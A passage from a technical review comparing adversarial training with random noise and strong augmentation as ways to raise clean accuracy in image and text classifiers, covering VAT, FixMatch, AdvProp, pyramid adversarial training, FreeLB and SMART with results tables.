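2. If the most likely class has a probability of at least 0.95, treat that class as the label. Otherwise, ignore the image for now.
3. Distort the image strongly with RandAugment and Cutout, and train the network to predict that label.

Neither method uses the network's gradients to choose the distortion. At equal label counts, both had far lower test errors than VAT:

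| Dataset | Labelled images | VAT (%) | UDA (%) | FixMatch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 36.03 | 5.43 | 5.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 11.05 | 4.32 | 4.26 |
| SVHN | 250 | 8.41 | 2.72 | 2.48 |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 5.98 | 2.23 | 2.28 |

All three methods used WideResNet-28-2, but the VAT figures come from an earlier paper on another method, MixMatch. Implementation also affects the results. With 250 CIFAR-10 labels, UDA's error was 8.82 per cent in Sohn and colleagues' own code instead of 5.43, though even the higher figure is about a quarter of VAT's error.

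UDA differs from VAT in more than the type of noise, although Xie, Dai and colleagues write that this is essentially the difference. UDA also ignores images on which the network is unsure and sharpens the predictions it uses as targets. Their comparison of augmentations shows that these features are not enough to beat VAT. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and only random crops and flips, UDA had an error of 10.94 per cent, almost the same as VAT's 11.05 per cent. UDA's error was 5.43 per cent with Cutout and 4.32 per cent with RandAugment, so the large improvement came from stronger random changes.

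Sohn and colleagues ran the most direct test by replacing the strong distortion in step 3 with VAT's perturbation. With 250 CIFAR-10 labels, the error was 32.26 per cent, compared with 5.07 per cent for RandAugment and 10.99 per cent for blending random pairs of images. The VAT version used a confidence threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.95, but this is unlikely to explain the 27-point gap, because the error only ranged from 4.84 to 6.40 per cent when they varied the threshold from 0.25 to 0.99 with random augmentation.

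In FixMatch, the adversarial perturbation reached about 68 per cent accuracy, which was much better than weak random changes but much worse than strong ones. When step 3 used only flips and shifts as the weak changes, accuracy peaked at 45 per cent and then collapsed to 12 per cent. The experiment did not include random noise of the same size as VAT's perturbation, so it does not isolate the effect of the adversarial direction.

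Xie, Dai and colleagues explain the advantage of strong augmentation with a graph in which each image is a point and a line joins two images if augmentation can turn one into the other. If augmentation never changes the correct label, a label on one image can spread along the lines to every connected image, so the network needs at least one labelled image in each connected group.

If the images form k equally large groups and m images are chosen at random to be labelled, the chance that a new image belongs to a group without a label is (1 − 1/k)ᵐ. With 250 labels, this is about 78 per cent for 1,000 groups but only 8 per cent for 100 groups. Strong augmentation reduces the number of groups because it changes images enough to join more of them together. A small perturbation joins few images, whether its direction is random or adversarial. Xie, Dai and colleagues also note that VAT's noise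 often contains fine-grained patterns that real images lack.

This argument depends on choosing suitable transformations. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* reports that a poor choice can lower clean accuracy. StyleAug, which changes the style of images, lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 64.82 to 38.76 per cent, and DeepAug lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 90.25 to 80.92 per cent. VAT does not require knowing which transformations suit the data, so Sohn and colleagues tested it as an option for kinds of data that lack a good set of them.

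Strong augmentation also helps without unlabelled data. Sohn and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-2 with RandAugment on only the 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and got an error of 12.74 per cent. Oliver and colleagues tested VAT on the same architecture with the unlabelled images as well, and got a higher error of 13.86 per cent.

*Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) adds indirect evidence by reporting that random noise can still improve performance on clean images. In the ImageNet comparison by Krumpl and colleagues, a network trained with AutoAugment reached 77.52 per cent accuracy, compared with about 64 per cent for PGD training with a perturbation limit of 4/255, which suits defence rather than clean accuracy.

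### How much of the gain random noise supplies

The improvement from the random method divided by the improvement from VAT roughly measures how much the adversarial direction adds. The random method is RPT in the rows with all labels and the Π-Model in the rows with few labels.

| Experiment | Gain from random method (points) | Gain from VAT (points) | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all labels | 0.27 | 0.47 | 57% |
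| CIFAR-10, all labels | 0.37 | 0.86 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 3.89 | 6.40 | 61% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | 5.64 | 7.20 | 78% |

The first two rows are better evidence than the last two, because RPT and VAT differ only in the direction of the noise and in the ε that suited each. In those rows, random noise appears to supply about half of the gain on small images when labels are plentiful. VAT adds the other half, which is 0.2 points of accuracy on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but requires one extra forward and backward pass per update. In the last two rows, the Π-Model's random changes include augmentation and dropout as well as noise, so the shares probably overstate what noise alone would achieve.

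Random noise can also produce a much smaller share of the gain from adversarial training. With 100 labelled digits, RPT's error was 5.45 points higher than VAT's. On ImageNet, neither random noise nor one-step adversarial examples improved clean accuracy in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments.

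## Large ImageNet studies: separate normalisation, ablations and cost

Kurakin and colleagues passed clean and adversarial ImageNet images through the same normalisation layers, and accuracy on clean images did not improve. In 2019, Xie and colleagues gave each kind of image its own normalisation layers, and their networks did better on clean images than ordinarily trained networks.

### Batch normalisation and AdvProp

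Batch normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network on a steady scale. For each feature h that a layer computes, it takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the current batch of training images, and outputs

$$\hat h = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The scale γ and the offset β are learned weights. During training, the layer also keeps running averages of μ and σ. It uses these averages at test time, so the prediction for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch.

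Batch normalisation can cause problems when a batch mixes clean and adversarial images. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. A half-and-half batch has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. After normalisation, before γ and β apply, the clean features have a mean of −0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.71, instead of the 0 and 1 they would have in a batch of their own. Xie and colleagues argue that these mixed statistics fit neither kind of image, and that earlier mixed training lowered clean accuracy for this reason.

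Their method, AdvProp, adds an auxiliary set of batch normalisation layers. Each update has three steps:

1. Take a batch of clean images and attack the network with PGD, using the auxiliary layers, to make an adversarial version of each image.
2. Compute the loss on the clean images with the main layers, and the loss on the adversarial images with the auxiliary layers.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights. The convolutional layers and all other shared parts learn from both kinds of image, and each set of normalisation layers learns only from its own.

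After training, AdvProp discards the auxiliary layers and uses the main ones for every test image, so the finished network is the same size as an ordinary one.

Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp mainly on EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. They also used AutoAugment to train all the EfficientNets. Perturbation sizes are on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

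| Network | Ordinary training (%) | AdvProp, ε = 1 (%) | AdvProp, ε = 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 77.1 |
| B3 | 81.7 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| B5 | 83.7 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| B7 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.2 |

The 0.7-point gain on B7 amounts to 350 more correctly classified images out of 50,000, more than chance in the selection of test images would easily explain. The gains on B0 to B4 are only 0.2 to 0.4 points, and some of that may come from using the test images to pick the best of the four perturbation sizes.

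Large networks did best with stronger attacks and small ones with weaker attacks. B0 lost 0.2 points at ε = 4, while raising ε to 6 brought B7 to 85.3 per cent. The even larger B8 rose from 84.8 to 85.5 per cent. This fits the idea that adversarial examples act as a regulariser, since a small network has less overfitting to correct. Removing the projection step from PGD, or starting it from the clean image instead of a random point, changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points on the three networks tested.

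### Gains without separate layers

On ResNets, an older family of networks, adversarial training with PGD (ε = 4) lowered accuracy without the auxiliary layers but raised it with them.

| Network | Ordinary training (%) | Mixed training, shared layers | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3 | −1.8 | +0.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0 | −2.0 | +0.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3 | −1.4 | +0.8 |

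The auxiliary normalisation layers were hardly needed on the largest EfficientNets. Without them, mixed training with ε = 4 brought B7 to 85.1 per cent, a gain of 0.6 points compared with AdvProp's 0.7. The layers added 0.9 points on B0, about 0.5 on the middle sizes, 0.3 on B6 and 0.1 on B7.

Xie and colleagues suggest that earlier teams saw only drops in accuracy because they used weaker networks and a much larger ε of 16. That can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-200 lost 1.4 points at ε = 4. Network design seems to matter too, but the team doesn't explain why.

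Xie and colleagues ran clean test images through the auxiliary layers to measure how differently the networks process clean and adversarial images. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points on B0 but only 1.9 on B7. Larger networks apparently represent the two kinds of image more similarly, so they need separate layers less.

Training on adversarial images alone for 175 epochs (passes through the training set) and then on clean images alone also helped a large network. B7 reached 84.8 per cent accuracy, 0.3 points above ordinary training. The smaller B3 ended 0.2 points below ordinary training, but would have been 3.5 points below without the clean phase.

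AdvProp's gains were much larger on three harder test sets. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and snow, at five strengths. Its score is an error rate relative to that of AlexNet, an early network, so lower is better. ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen for their difficulty, and Stylized-ImageNet replaces the texture of each image while keeping the shapes. For B7, the results were:

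| Test set | Ordinary training | Mixed training, shared layers | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, relative error (%) | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy (%) | 37.7 | 40.4 | 44.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy (%) | 21.8 | 25.1 | 26.6 |

Separate normalisation layers made a clear difference for B7 on all three, even though they raised its accuracy on the standard test set by only 0.1 points.

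### AdvProp against random augmentation

Xie and colleagues also compared adversarial examples with AutoAugment. They started from a simpler standard recipe of random crops and similar changes, and used ε = 4 for AdvProp.

| Network | Simple recipe (%) | With AutoAugment | With AdvProp | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 76.8 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| B3 | 81.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| B5 | 83.2 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
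| B7 | 84.0 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +1.2 |

AutoAugment did better on the small networks and AdvProp on the large ones. On B7, the gain from using both is nearly the sum of their separate gains, so the network must have learned something from the adversarial examples that it did not learn from AutoAugment.

However, AutoAugment may be a weak comparison for a network as large as B7, because it applies distortions at a fixed strength chosen by an automatic search on a smaller task. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) showed that larger networks do best with stronger distortions. Its method has only two settings, the number of operations per image and their strength, so it is easy to tune for each network. It raised B7's accuracy from the same 84.0 per cent to 85.0 per cent.

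Random augmentation of a suitable strength therefore did as well on B7 as AdvProp without AutoAugment, and it needed no adversarial attack. AdvProp with AutoAugment was 0.2 points higher, at 85.2 per cent. The figures come from separate experiments, and Xie and colleagues did not try AdvProp combined with RandAugment.

Xie and colleagues also did not put images with random noise through the auxiliary layers. Unlike ordinary training, AdvProp shows the network two versions of every image, adds normalisation layers, and perturbs one version in an adversarial direction, so comparing it with ordinary training cannot separate the effects of these changes. As evidence about random noise, they cite Kurakin and colleagues, who failed to improve clean accuracy with it, but that network had only one set of normalisation layers.

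### Random noise with separate layers

Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?*, filled part of this gap on CIFAR-10. They made two copies of each batch. The first got weak augmentation (flips, crops and Cutout) and passed through the main normalisation layers. The second got a stronger change and passed through the auxiliary ones. They compared this with a network with one set of normalisation layers, trained with the stronger change alone. The figures are all for WideResNet-28-2.

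| Stronger change | One set of layers (%) | Two copies, separate layers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 93.2 | 95.2 |
| Adversarial noise | 94.7 | 95.2 |
| AugMix | 94.8 | 95.7 |
| RandAugment | 95.8 | 96.3 |

(AugMix blends several randomly augmented versions of the same image.) With weak augmentation alone, the network reached 94.9 per cent accuracy. With separate normalisation layers, Gaussian and adversarial noise both gave accuracy 0.3 points higher than that. RandAugment was 1.1 points more accurate than either type of noise.

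The tie doesn't show that the direction of the noise is irrelevant, because the team did not match the sizes of the two perturbations. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives a typical L2 length of about 11 on a CIFAR-10 image if pixel values run from 0 to 1. An adversarial perturbation at AdvProp's usual maximum of 4/255 has a length of at most 0.87. In theory, random noise has to be much longer than an adversarial step to have a similar effect, and these results are compatible with that. For someone who only wants clean accuracy, though, the size of the noise doesn't matter, and Gaussian noise gave the same result without the extra computation of an attack.

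Merchant and colleagues then added the parts of their method one at a time, with RandAugment as the stronger change:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| RandAugment | 95.8 |
| Two RandAugment copies of each image | 95.8 |
| Two RandAugment copies, separate layers | 95.8 |
| One RandAugment copy and one weakly augmented copy, shared layers | 96.1 |
| The same, with separate means and standard deviations | 96.1 |
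| The same, with separate scales and offsets too | 96.3 |

Mixing in weakly augmented images, with no change to the network, produced more than half of the gain. Separate means and standard deviations, which Xie and colleagues thought were the key to AdvProp, added nothing. The last 0.2 points required a separate γ and β for each kind of image.

The earlier example shows why separate γ and β might be enough. Shared statistics gave the clean features a mean of −0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.71. A scale (γ) of 1.41 and an offset (β) of 1 return them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The adversarial features need the same scale but an offset of −1, so no single pair of γ and β can undo the mixing for both kinds of image.

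Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, reached the same conclusion on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and real adversarial examples. When the normalisation statistics, scales and offsets were all shared, the network's robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end of training. With shared statistics but separate scales and offsets, it matched AdvProp. The same was true of two kinds of normalisation that do not use batch statistics. The test measured whether the network kept its robust accuracy during mixed training, so it supports the explanation more than any particular gain in clean accuracy.

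The main normalisation layers needed weakly augmented images. When Merchant and colleagues used unaltered images for those layers, accuracy was 1.6 points lower than with RandAugment alone, probably because the network overfitted them. With weak augmentation, their random version of AdvProp also worked on ImageNet, where it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.6 per cent with RandAugment to 77.9 per cent. Two sets of normalisation layers can thus improve accuracy without adversarial examples.

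### Comparisons at equal cost

AdvProp with a five-step attack costs about seven times as much as ordinary training. For every image, the network makes one forward and backward pass on the clean version, five to compute the attack and one on the adversarial version. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, measured what remains of the gain when this cost is taken into account. Their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet were:

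| Training | Epochs | Relative cost | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 105 | 1 | 76.2 |
| AdvProp, five-step attack | 105 | 7 | 77.0 |
| AdvProp, five-step attack | 15 | 1 | 66.8 |
| AdvProp, one-step attack | 105 | 3 | 77.5 |
| AdvProp, one-step attack | 35 | 1 | 73.9 |
| Fast AdvProp | 87 | 1 | 76.5 |

The one-step attack gave higher clean accuracy than the five-step attack and used less than half the compute. But with the same compute as ordinary training, both versions of AdvProp did much worse, because the network saw each image far fewer times.

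Fast AdvProp saves computation by attacking only a fifth of the images in each batch and by using the attack's backward pass for training as well. The attack starts by adding random noise to an image and computing the gradient with respect to the input. The same backward pass also yields the gradient with respect to the weights. An epoch takes 1.2 times as much computation as an ordinary one, so the team cut the number of epochs from 105 to 87 to compensate.

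Recycling the gradients caused a new form of label leaking. The network classified 88.0 per cent of the adversarial training images correctly, but only 73.3 per cent of the clean ones. Mei and colleagues traced this to the batch statistics, which carried information from the attack into the training step. Shuffling the adversarial images between processors removed the leak and raised test accuracy from 74.5 to 75.1 per cent. They also had to halve the weight of the adversarial images and adjust how fast different layers learned. Without these two changes, accuracy was 76.20 per cent, the same as with ordinary training.

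The final gain is therefore only 0.3 points, and it took some work to get. The gain was the same on ResNet-152 and zero on ResNet-101. Because Fast AdvProp recycles the noisy images, it trains on as many randomly perturbed images as adversarial ones. Mei and colleagues report no run with the noisy images alone, so random noise might account for some of the gain.

The table has no ordinary training run that matches AdvProp's compute, which would take 315 epochs for the one-step version and 735 for the five-step version. The closest comparison uses two random augmentations, Mixup and CutMix, which need longer training. With 180 epochs for Mixup and 210 for CutMix, adding Fast AdvProp without extra compute gave only "comparable" clean accuracy, though it improved results on corrupted images.

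Results from Merchant and colleagues give a rough idea of how well random augmentation works with more computation. They trained ResNet-50 for 180 epochs, about 1.7 times the ordinary training budget of Mei and colleagues. With RandAugment, accuracy was 77.6 per cent, level with one-step AdvProp at three times the ordinary budget. Their version with two copies and separate layers reached 77.9 per cent at about 3.4 times that budget. The two teams' training set-ups differ, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little. Still, these figures give no evidence that adversarial examples improve ResNet-50's clean accuracy more than random augmentation does with similar computation.

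### Vision transformers and pyramid perturbations

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and passes the tokens through layers that combine information from all of them. It uses layer normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation within each example instead of across the batch, so AdvProp's auxiliary batch normalisation layers have no direct counterpart in a ViT.

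Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, changed the perturbation instead. They start from the observation that pixel-by-pixel changes can destroy an object if they are large, while a change in brightness can be large and leave the object recognisable. Their perturbation is a sum of changes at several scales:

$$x_{adv} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(x + \sum_{s} m_s\,\mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}(\delta_s)\Big)$$

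At scale s, all the pixels in an s × s square share one value per colour channel. The inner clip limits each value to ±ε, the multiplier mₛ enlarges it, and the outer clip keeps the result within the normal brightness range. The usual scales are 32, 16 and 1, with multipliers of 20, 10 and 1 and ε = 6/255. An attack can shift a whole 32 × 32 square by up to 120/255, nearly half the brightness range, but can change single pixels within it by only 6/255 more. PGD computes all the values together in five steps, targeting a randomly chosen wrong label because attacks based on the true label caused label leaking.

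Herrmann and colleagues included the control that the AdvProp paper lacks by training ViT-B/16 (16 × 16 patches) with random pixel and random pyramid perturbations. They also used RandAugment to train every network. The second column shows results for the same networks after further training on larger, clean images.

| Added to RandAugment | Accuracy at 224 × 224 (%) | Accuracy at 384 × 384 (%) |
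|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.92 | 81.44 |
| Random pixel noise | 79.72 | 81.32 |
| Random pyramid noise | 80.06 | 81.42 |
| Adversarial pixel noise | 80.42 | 82.24 |
| Adversarial pyramid noise | 81.71 | 83.26 |

This is the best evidence from ImageNet that the adversarial direction matters. At the smaller image size, choosing the direction adversarially rather than randomly added 0.70 points for pixel noise and 1.65 points for pyramid noise. Random pyramid noise produced only about 8 per cent of the gain from adversarial pyramid noise, whereas random noise produced roughly half of the adversarial gain in Miyato and colleagues' experiments on small images.

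Those earlier experiments tuned the size of the random noise separately, which may explain part of the difference. Herrmann and colleagues tried a range of strengths for the adversarial perturbations, but the main text describes no such search for the random ones, so stronger random noise might have helped more.

Both the shape of the perturbation and the handling of dropout affected accuracy. A single layer of 16 × 16 squares gave 81.20 per cent, so coarse changes alone were better than pixel changes alone. Researchers usually turn dropout off during an attack, but Herrmann and colleagues kept it on and dropped the same units for a clean image and its adversarial version. Without dropout on the adversarial images, pyramid training reached only 79.43 per cent, below the network trained without adversarial examples.

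Pixel attacks were less reliable on other networks. On MLP-Mixer, another design without batch normalisation, they lowered accuracy from 78.27 to 77.17 per cent, while pyramid attacks raised it to 79.29. On a very small transformer, pixel attacks raised accuracy by 1.1 points with weak RandAugment but lowered it by 1.5 points with a stronger setting, presumably because the network was too small to handle both the attacks and strong augmentation. Pyramid attacks helped at both settings. They also helped after pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21K collection, raising accuracy from 84.42 to 85.35 per cent.

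### Separate tokens

Rebuffi and colleagues applied AdvProp's separation to transformers. A ViT has a classification token, a list of 768 learned numbers that passes through the layers with the patch tokens. The team used two versions of this token, one for clean images and one for adversarial images, and shared everything else. They call such small separate parts adapters. The attack used two PGD steps and ε = 4/255.

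| Training of ViT-B/16 | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.64 |
| Pure adversarial | 76.88 |
| Mixed, everything shared | 82.37 |
| Mixed, separate classification tokens | 83.56 |
| Mixed, separate scales and offsets in layer normalisation | 83.63 |
| Mixed, separate tokens, 40 per cent of the weight on clean images | 83.76 |

Adding 768 parameters to a network of 86 million turned a 0.27-point drop in accuracy into a 0.92-point gain. Rebuffi and colleagues say they have no theory of why such a small change has such a large effect. It may be enough to give the network a signal of whether each image is clean or adversarial.

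One-step attacks failed here because the network learned to resist the one-step perturbations without becoming robust in general. Clean accuracy was 81.0 to 81.3 per cent, more than a point below ordinary training. Mei and colleagues had found that one-step AdvProp worked well on ResNet-50, but they used a perturbation size of only 1/255. One-step attacks need the least computation, but they are therefore not reliable in every setting.

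The gain of about one point came on top of RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix, so weak augmentation does not explain it. But Rebuffi and colleagues did not try random noise with separate tokens or train the ordinary network for longer. Both experiments would be worth doing, because Merchant and colleagues got a gain from separate normalisation without adversarial examples.

The same method improved a smaller transformer's accuracy on all seven other datasets the team tried, including a rise from 94.63 to 97.07 per cent on CIFAR-10. Each result is the best from four perturbation sizes, and the largest, 8/255, lowered accuracy on two of the datasets. Cubuk and colleagues got a similar CIFAR-10 result, 97.3 per cent, using RandAugment on a convolutional network, WideResNet-28-10.

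### Smaller gains with better recipes

Rebuffi and colleagues' ordinary ViT-B/16 reached 82.64 per cent accuracy, compared with 81.71 per cent for Herrmann and colleagues' pyramid-trained ViT-B/16 at the same image size. A better ordinary training recipe thus improved accuracy more than the pyramid attack did. In Rebuffi and colleagues' comparison, pyramid training raised the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 by only 0.50 points, to 83.14 per cent, compared with a gain of 1.79 points in the original study.

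In *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) show the same pattern within a single study. They trained a smaller transformer, ViT-S/16, for 300 epochs with either weak augmentation (crops and flips) or strong augmentation (which adds RandAugment and Mixup). They also introduced a universal attack that needs less computation. It keeps one pyramid perturbation for the whole dataset, rather than computing a new one for each image, and improves it a little at every update using gradients that training computes anyway. Training with it still takes twice as long as ordinary training, because the network sees each image with and without the perturbation.

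| Training | Weak augmentation (%) | Strong augmentation (%) | Hours on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.90 | 79.85 | 12.7 |
| Pyramid, one step | 73.52 | 79.46 | 36.5 |
| Pyramid, three steps | 74.68 | 80.19 | 61.8 |
| Pyramid, five steps | 74.18 | 80.10 | 88.9 |
| Universal pyramid | 74.57 | 80.28 | 26.6 |

Strong random augmentation raised accuracy by almost seven points without changing the training time. Pyramid attacks added up to 1.9 points when combined with weak augmentation but less than half a point with strong augmentation, and training took three to seven times as long. Random augmentation could also supply most of the gain that pyramid attacks gave with weak augmentation.

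The universal pattern did as well as the individual ones although it was a much weaker attack, causing far fewer errors during training. A strong attack is evidently not necessary for a gain in clean accuracy. The gain did depend on the coarse structure, since universal patterns without it left accuracy slightly below ordinary training at every size tested. Chiang and colleagues report no random control. A random pyramid pattern would be a useful one, since it would take about the same amount of computation.

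They did examine one theoretical explanation for such gains, that perturbations lead training to flatter minima. Individual pyramid attacks led to sharper minima than ordinary training, and the universal pattern made no visible difference, so flatness does not explain the gain in either case.

None of these studies reports figures for an ordinary transformer trained for as long as the adversarially trained one. Herrmann and colleagues come closest, stating that more training time does not improve the ordinary ViT-B/16, but they give no numbers.

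### Use since 2023

Chiang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the extra computation these methods require had kept them out of standard training pipelines. It is unclear whether the main image-recognition recipes of 2025 and 2026 use adversarial examples to raise clean accuracy.

*Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) applies adversarial training to microscope images of cells, which can look different from one laboratory run to the next for reasons unrelated to biology. The method perturbs the means and standard deviations of the network's internal features, the same quantities that batch normalisation computes. It uses gradient ascent to find the change in these statistics that most increases the loss, then trains the network on the same images with the altered statistics. An extra loss term keeps the network's predictions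 on the clean and altered versions close together. The perturbation imitates the variation between laboratory runs, so the method is meant to improve accuracy on images from new runs more than on images like those in the training set.

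## Experiments on language models and graphs

On ImageNet, adversarial training raised clean accuracy mostly with separate normalisation layers, coarse perturbations or very large networks. On text, it has worked with less need for such aids. Several teams have tried replacing the perturbations found by gradients with random noise, with conflicting results.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

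Every brightness value in an image can change slightly, but a sentence is a sequence of words from a fixed vocabulary. Networks traditionally receive each word as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that word's position and 0s everywhere else. Changing the 1 to 0.99 gives a vector that represents no word. The smallest real change is to replace a word, which can reverse the label, as when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) add in *FreeLB* that replacements that keep the label are hard to find without human checking, because a word's meaning depends on its context.

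Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, moved the perturbation one layer into the network. The first layer looks up an embedding for each word, which is a list of a few hundred learned numbers, and these can change by any amount. If s is all the embeddings of a text joined end to end, the perturbation is

$$r_{adv} = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s L(\theta, s, y)$$

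This is the L2 version of FGSM, applied to embeddings instead of pixels. An average review in IMDB, a set of film reviews, has 239 words, so with 256 numbers per word, s has 61,184 entries. A perturbation of length 5, which worked very well in the experiments, changes a typical entry by about 0.02.

The network learns the embeddings, so it could make the perturbation harmless by scaling them up enormously. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the embeddings to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the vocabulary, weighted by word frequency.

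A perturbed embedding matches no real word, so an attacker who can only type text cannot produce it. The team therefore proposes the method only as a regulariser, to make the classifier more accurate on ordinary text.

### Text classification with random controls

The classifier was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one word at a time, and had been pretrained to predict the next word in similar texts. As a control, Miyato and colleagues replaced the adversarial perturbations with Gaussian noise of a scaled length. They ran this control on IMDB and on DBpedia, a set of Wikipedia pages in 14 categories that has no unlabelled examples.

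| Training | IMDB error (%) | DBpedia error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.39 | 0.90 |
| Random noise on labelled texts | 7.20 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial, labelled texts | 6.21 | 0.79 |
| Random noise on labelled and unlabelled texts | 6.78 | – |
| Virtual adversarial training (VAT) | 5.91 | 0.76 |

On IMDB, random noise on the labelled reviews gave only 16 per cent of the gain from adversarial training. With the unlabelled reviews as well, it gave 41 per cent of the gain from VAT. Adversarial perturbations beat random ones by 0.99 and 0.87 points in these two comparisons. Each gap is more than 200 of the 25,000 test reviews, which is too large to be explained by the choice of test set. On DBpedia, the gap between random noise and adversarial training is 42 of 70,000 pages, which could be due to chance.

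These comparisons are fairly clean because ordinary training already included dropout on the embeddings and the controls changed only the perturbation. The main doubt is whether the random noise was the right size. The team tuned the dropout rate for each method and the perturbation size for the adversarial ones, but does not mention separately tuning the size of the random noise, which in theory should be much larger than the adversarial perturbation.

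The learned embeddings hint at what the adversarial direction adds. "Good" and "bad" fit into the same sentences, so a network trained to predict the next word gives them similar embeddings. After ordinary training on IMDB, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good". It was sixth after training with random noise, 19th after adversarial training and 21st after VAT. A step from "good" towards "bad" would raise the loss on a film review, so adversarial training pushes the two embeddings apart, while random noise in 61,184 dimensions almost never points in that direction.

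Miyato and colleagues report no random control for three other datasets. Adversarial training lowered the error from 6.24 to 5.61 per cent on product reviews, from 7.40 to 7.12 on news articles and from 17.9 to 16.8 on Rotten Tomatoes, which consists of short extracts from film reviews. VAT also helped on the first two but raised the error on Rotten Tomatoes to 19.1 per cent. For that dataset, the team used 9,596 labelled training extracts of about 20 words each and added almost eight million unlabelled reviews. They suspect that the penalty on the unlabelled texts outweighed the loss on the labelled ones, so the network gave stable answers at the expense of correct ones.

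### FreeLB

By 2019, text classifiers usually started from a large transformer, such as BERT or RoBERTa, pre-trained to learn general patterns from a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller labelled set. Researchers often compare fine-tuning methods on GLUE, a benchmark of nine language tasks with between 634 and 393,000 training examples each.

FreeLB, short for "free large-batch" training, is a cheaper way to use a multi-step attack during fine-tuning:

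1. Add a small amount of random noise to the embeddings.
2. Run one forward and backward pass. Store the gradient for the weights, and use the gradient for the embeddings to move the perturbation one step in the direction that raises the loss, staying within an L2 limit.
3. Repeat step 2 until it has run K times in total.
4. Update the weights once, using the average of the K stored gradients.

PGD training runs the same kind of attack but trains the model only on the final perturbation, whereas FreeLB trains it on every perturbation along the way. For about the same computation, the model therefore trains on perturbations of several sizes. The first perturbation is the random starting noise, which makes up a third of what FreeLB trains on when K = 3.

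Zhu and colleagues used FreeLB, their adversarial training method, to raise BERT-base's overall GLUE test score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. The 88.8 comes from an ensemble of seven models per task. Scores fell on some tasks. On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, BERT-base's test accuracy fell from 84.8 to 83.5 per cent.

The gains for a single RoBERTa-large model are easier to judge from the median of five runs on validation data. They were largest on two small tasks. On RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 85.6 to 88.1 per cent. On CoLA, where it judges whether a sentence is grammatical, the score, a correlation multiplied by 100, rose from 67.6 to 71.1. On the much larger MNLI, which is similar to RTE, the gain was 0.4 points. RTE has only 277 validation examples, so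 the gain there amounts to seven examples, and scores varied by more than a point from run to run.

Plain PGD training also beat ordinary fine-tuning on both small tasks, with 87.4 on RTE and 69.7 on CoLA. FreeLB's extra gain depended on how it handled dropout. Dropout normally switches off a different random set of units on each pass, so each attack step targets a slightly different network. Keeping the same units off throughout the attack raised FreeLB's CoLA score from 69.3 to 71.1, about half of its total gain. Herrmann and colleagues later handled dropout similarly in image transformers.

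FreeLB raised RoBERTa-large's test accuracy from 64.4 to 65.4 per cent on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions. On CommonsenseQA, it raised accuracy by 1.25 points on validation data but only 0.1 points on the test set. Zhu and colleagues compare FreeLB with ordinary fine-tuning and other adversarial methods, but their main experiments have no random-noise control.

### SMART

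Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, keep the ordinary loss on clean text and add a smoothness penalty:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}_S\big(p(x),\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is the embedded text, p(x) is again the model's label probabilities, and KL_S is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. SMART applies VAT's penalty, with small changes, to the fine-tuning of pre-trained models. It finds δ with one gradient step and sets ε to 0.00001.

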